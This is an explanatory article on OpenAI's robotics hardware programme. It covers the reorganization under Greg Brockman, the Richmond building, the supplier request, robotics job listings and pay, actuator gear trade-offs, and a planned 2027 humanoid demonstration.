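OpenAI is designing a robot body for a general-purpose model to control. Since November 2026, the people designing it have been part of the Applied organization under Greg Brockman.

OpenAI has not published a description of Applied, which appears to be the part of the company that turns models into products to sell. In May 2025, OpenAI made Fidji Simo its CEO of Applications, a new post that put product and commercial work under one leader, according to People Matters' *OpenAI's No. 2 executive Fidji Simo steps down from full-time role*. Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons* (2026) reported that Brockman took over the product organization when Simo went on medical leave in April 2026. The Decoder's *Greg Brockman consolidates OpenAI's product teams* reported that his interim role became official in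 May, while OpenAI still expected Simo to return. On July 9, Simo told staff that recovery was taking longer than expected and became a part-time adviser.

In August, the chief revenue officer and the former chief operating officer also announced their departures. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) quotes a source who calls Brockman "a founder in founder mode". Brockman thus came to run the organization because a colleague fell ill and several executives left, months before the organization had any role in robotics.

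Robotics was not part of the May plan. AIChief's *OpenAI reshuffles leaders to conquer AI agent race* lists four groups under Brockman: the core product, business customers, consumer services such as health and shopping, and a group for infrastructure, advertising and growth. OpenAI has not said whether the robot builders joined one of these or became a fifth group.

### Research under Chen, hardware under Brockman

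OpenAI has not explained why it put robotics research and robot hardware under different executives, so the likely benefits and drawbacks of the split have to be inferred.

Putting robot hardware in Applied could shorten the route to a product. Applied already has customers, salespeople and experience shipping products, which a research group usually lacks. Brockman also knows the most likely early customer, OpenAI itself. Huxiu's *OpenAI 重新造机器人* (2026), citing Business Insider, lists data centres among the early uses the robotics team was considering. A 2025 newsletter from The Verge, copied on techyes, lists Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project, among Brockman's responsibilities. If OpenAI's robots worked in its own data centres, the company would control the machine and the task and could keep a recording of every failure, advantages it lacked when it supplied models to Figure.

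The risk is a gap between the people who train the model and those who build the robot. One job listing shows where it would open. OpenAI's *Control Systems Software Engineer, Robotics* describes an engineer who would design the layers of control "from actuators all the way up to whole-robot policy" and work with machine-learning engineers on reinforcement learning. In effect, this engineer decides what the model has to specify and what the robot's own software handles. That decision affects both groups, which now have different bosses. According to The Verge's newsletter, Brockman and Mark Chen were each expected to report to Altman. If that is still so, Altman is the first person up the chain with authority over both groups.

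The separation is also new. When OpenAI advertised for an actuator designer on May 28, 2026, the listing gave the department as "Research".

Priorities could be a bigger problem than reporting lines. Applied is trying to win business customers from Anthropic before a share sale. OpenAI's annualized revenue from business customers rose 32% in July, according to Axios' *OpenAI replaces revenue lead as Greg Brockman builds his presence* (2026), and an executive won't give a prototype robot as much attention as that business. Simo, Applied's previous leader, was also among those who warned staff against "side quests". 宋 dates that warning to March 2026, and an early-April Axios report supports the date.

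The gap may not be wide in practice, because OpenAI's robot engineers can still share a laboratory with Chen's researchers. The engineers work in San Francisco and must be there in person four or five days a week, depending on the job. That requirement also partly answers the argument Figure's Brett Adcock made in March 2026 that OpenAI could not keep up the daily presence hardware needs.

### Caitlin Kalinowski and the Richmond building

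The hardware programme began with Caitlin Kalinowski, who had worked on Apple hardware and on Meta's Orion glasses. 宋 writes that Kalinowski joined in November 2024 to run robotics and consumer hardware, and resigned in March 2026 over OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon. The resignation is therefore poor evidence of trouble in the robot programme. Robotics openings more than doubled between May and September, after Kalinowski left.

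OpenAI also leased a building at 1411 Harbour Way in Richmond, across the bay from San Francisco, on March 9, according to county property records cited by Richmondside. The building has 202,000 square feet (about 18,800 square metres) on a waterfront site of nearly 16 acres. City officials, including the mayor, confirmed that OpenAI was coming, though the company had not announced it.

OpenAI has not confirmed what the building is for. SFist's *OpenAI to Expand to East Bay* (2026) attributes the claim that it will house robot manufacturing to the San Francisco Business Times, which relied on an unnamed source and county records. CoStar News' *OpenAI inks deal for potential robotics hub in California's Bay Area* (2026) says only that the site "could be used to make robots". The building is probably connected with robots, because OpenAI had planned its second data-collection laboratory for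 Richmond. But that plan doesn't show that OpenAI will manufacture robots there, since the building is large enough for both a factory and a laboratory where people steer robot arms.

钛媒体's *OpenAI 曾说只做大脑，如今招了 27 个制造身体的员工* infers more from the building's electricity supply, which can deliver more than 14,000 amperes. It concludes that OpenAI will combine robot test stations with a cluster of AI processors. At 480 volts, a common supply for US industrial buildings, 14,000 amperes would be roughly 12 megawatts, enough for a small data centre. However, the developer fitted the building out for Moxion Power, a battery company that failed in 2024. A battery company has its own reasons to want a lot of electricity, so OpenAI probably didn't choose the supply.

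### Robot parts and the Jony Ive device

In January 2026, OpenAI asked American manufacturers for proposals in its *RFP for US Hardware Manufacturing*, which has separate lists for robotics, consumer devices and data centres. The robotics list covers actuators (the powered joints of a robot), precision bearings, gearboxes, motors, permanent magnets, power electronics and harmonic drives. A harmonic drive is a compact gear with a flexible toothed ring, which robot makers like because it has almost no play. A company would source these parts to build its own joints rather than buy finished arms.

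OpenAI's *Strengthening the US AI supply chain* gives the company's aims as shorter timelines and a more resilient supply. OpenAI's request to manufacturers names no sum of money, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Seeks US Suppliers for Planned Robotics, AI Device Push* (2026). Manufacturers could apply until June 2026, and 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI planned to choose among them in 2027. A robot that OpenAI shows that year will therefore probably contain parts from sources other than these manufacturers.

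The consumer list, with its displays, advanced chips and packaging, belongs to a different programme, the device that OpenAI is developing with Jony Ive, Apple's former design chief. The two efforts are easy to confuse because Kalinowski's job covered both robot and consumer hardware, and Altman considered spinning both off. According to The Verge's newsletter, Peter Welinder heads consumer hardware and reports to Altman. Shao mentions the move of "hardware teams" to Applied in describing the break-up of the robotics team, and does not suggest that the Ive device moved with them.

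### Jobs, skills and pay

OpenAI's job listings are the most detailed public record of the hardware work. In mid-August 2026, OpenAI showed 23 openings related to robotics out of 734 in the whole company. Sorted by their titles, they look like this:

| Kind of work | Openings |
|---|---|
| Motors, mechanics, electronics, firmware and safety | 11 |
| Models, simulation and other software | 6 |
| Data collection and field support | 3 |
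| Purchasing, inventory and legal | 3 |

About a quarter of the openings were for work on models and software, the work affected by the switch to general-purpose models. If OpenAI separated this work from the rest when it divided the staff in November, most of the jobs it had been trying to fill went to Brockman's organization.

The actuator jobs are the most revealing. OpenAI's *Actuator Design Engineer* (2026) is a job designing custom actuators, with separate specialists working on the gears and the motor's magnetic design. OpenAI's *Mechanical Design Engineer, Motor Design & Prototyping* covers the motor's stator (the fixed part) and rotor (the spinning part). OpenAI's *Electrical Engineer, Actuator test infrastructure* is a job building the test rigs.

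A company would go to this trouble because a motor and its gears involve an awkward compromise. Ignoring friction, a gearbox with ratio $N$ changes the motor's torque $\tau_m$ and rotational inertia $J_m$, as felt at the joint, to

$$\tau_{\text{joint}} = N\,\tau_m, \qquad J_{\text{joint}} = N^2 J_m$$

A gear ratio of 100 multiplies a small motor's torque by 100, but it also multiplies the motor's inertia, as felt at the joint, by 10,000, so the arm hits hard when it touches something unexpectedly. With a ratio of 10, the inertia rises only a hundredfold and the joint gives way more easily, but the motor has to produce ten times the torque to do the same job, so it is bigger or runs hotter. Designers who control both the motor and the gearbox can choose the compromise that suits the model.

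Joints that yield on contact may matter more for a robot run by a slow general-purpose model, because they can absorb a small positioning error before the model processes the next image. Huxiu argues more broadly that touch, actuators and low-level control become the scarce abilities as general models take over the understanding of tasks. Astra's results with the block and the puzzle piece fit this argument well, though better hardware alone would not have solved the problem of how to push the piece in.

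The listings that give pay show how much OpenAI values each skill. All of these jobs also come with shares.

| Job | Base pay |
|---|---|
| Control systems software engineer | $380,000–$460,000 |
| Actuator design engineer | $342,000–$445,000 |
| Mechanical engineer, soft goods | $266,000–$295,000 |
| Technical program manager, actuators | $207,000–$285,000 |

The control engineer, at the top of the table, needs a background in classical control and has to write fast, reliable code in C++ or Rust. OpenAI would have little reason to pay so much for these skills if it expected Astra to run the motors by itself. The hiring suggests a layered robot, with a large model above conventional real-time control, so "general models can run robots" probably doesn't mean that the models control the motors directly.

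Some of the job listings cover work beyond the laboratory. OpenAI's listing for a *Technical Program Manager, Actuators*, which was open in late October, covers work from first goals to "production readiness". In the listing for a purchasing manager, which Huxiu quotes, OpenAI calls itself "a growing hardware company" and names high-volume manufacturing as a later stage. The lawyer's job includes legal work on commercializing robots.

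After the reorganization, Schnurr counted 15 robotics openings, less than 2% of 钟's total of more than 800, compared with about 3% in August. Part of the drop may come from differences in counting, since the August list included a job in the legal department. Hardware hiring continued, at least in the first days. The openings that 凤凰网 found on November 14 were for onboard computing, control software, motors and actuators, and 宋 found robotics jobs paying up to $485,000 still listed when Fortune's news broke.

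### What postings reveal about the robot

For Business Insider, Guy Hoffman, a professor of mechanical engineering at Cornell University, read all 27 robotics listings that OpenAI had open in the autumn. According to 钛媒体, the conclusion was that OpenAI was putting together a team to design custom robots. The listings mentioned laser rangefinders and batteries, which suggested a robot that moves around without a cable, but Hoffman could not tell whether it would have wheels or legs. Few of the jobs were in electronics, so he expected OpenAI to buy ordinary cameras, microphones and laser scanners.

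That last inference probably holds for sight and sound but not for touch. In 2025, OpenAI advertised for a *Mechanical Engineer, Sensing* to design new tactile sensors. Touch readings helped Astra considerably in simulated contact tasks, so tactile sensing is a sensible area for original work.

A hint about the outside of the robot comes from OpenAI's *Mechanical Engineer, Soft Goods Design* job, which involves foams, rubbers and fabrics, including sewn parts. OpenAI preferred candidates with experience of "A-surface" components, the visible outer surfaces of a product. A robot might need a good-looking cover if it works near people or appears in demonstrations, whereas an arm bolted to a laboratory bench does not need one.

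The job listings give no production numbers, delivery dates or prices, and we can't tell from them how far the work has progressed. OpenAI may have advertised for a gear designer because its first gearbox worked or because it failed. 钛媒体 takes the missing production target as a sign that OpenAI is building robots mainly to collect data for itself, like "walking servers". This is possible, but companies rarely put production targets in job listings, and the purchasing and legal jobs suggest that OpenAI at least wants the option of selling robots.

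### The humanoid and the 2027 demonstration

Altman has confirmed that OpenAI is developing a humanoid. According to 钛媒体, the reason is that the world is designed for people, so a human-shaped robot is a reasonable idea. Jonathan Hurst, a co-founder of the robot maker Agility, responded to this kind of argument in October by saying that the human shape is the easy part and may be pointless without the matching function. Altman might not disagree, since he told Fortune that the details of a robot's design are "less important than really figuring out... the brain that makes the robot work".

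Altman's target of a robot demonstration in 2027 is vague, and the coverage paraphrases his statement without quoting it or giving its date. Shao writes that Altman is "targeting a first public demonstration in 2027", 凤凰网 writes that he expects to show an impressive robot demonstration that year, and 钛媒体 writes that he promised Fortune a cool one. 宋 places the statement after the May 31 recruiting post, and 钛媒体's article was out by October 21, so Altman made it between those dates.

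The target is a demonstration in all three versions, and none mentions a product. OpenAI could meet it with a few minutes of video of a single prototype, similar to what Figure released in 2024. Altman set the target before Fortune reported the reorganization. OpenAI has since repeated its commitment to robots without giving a date.

OpenAI has not disclosed the humanoid's size, how it moves, what kind of hands it has or which model will control it. It has also not named any parts suppliers.
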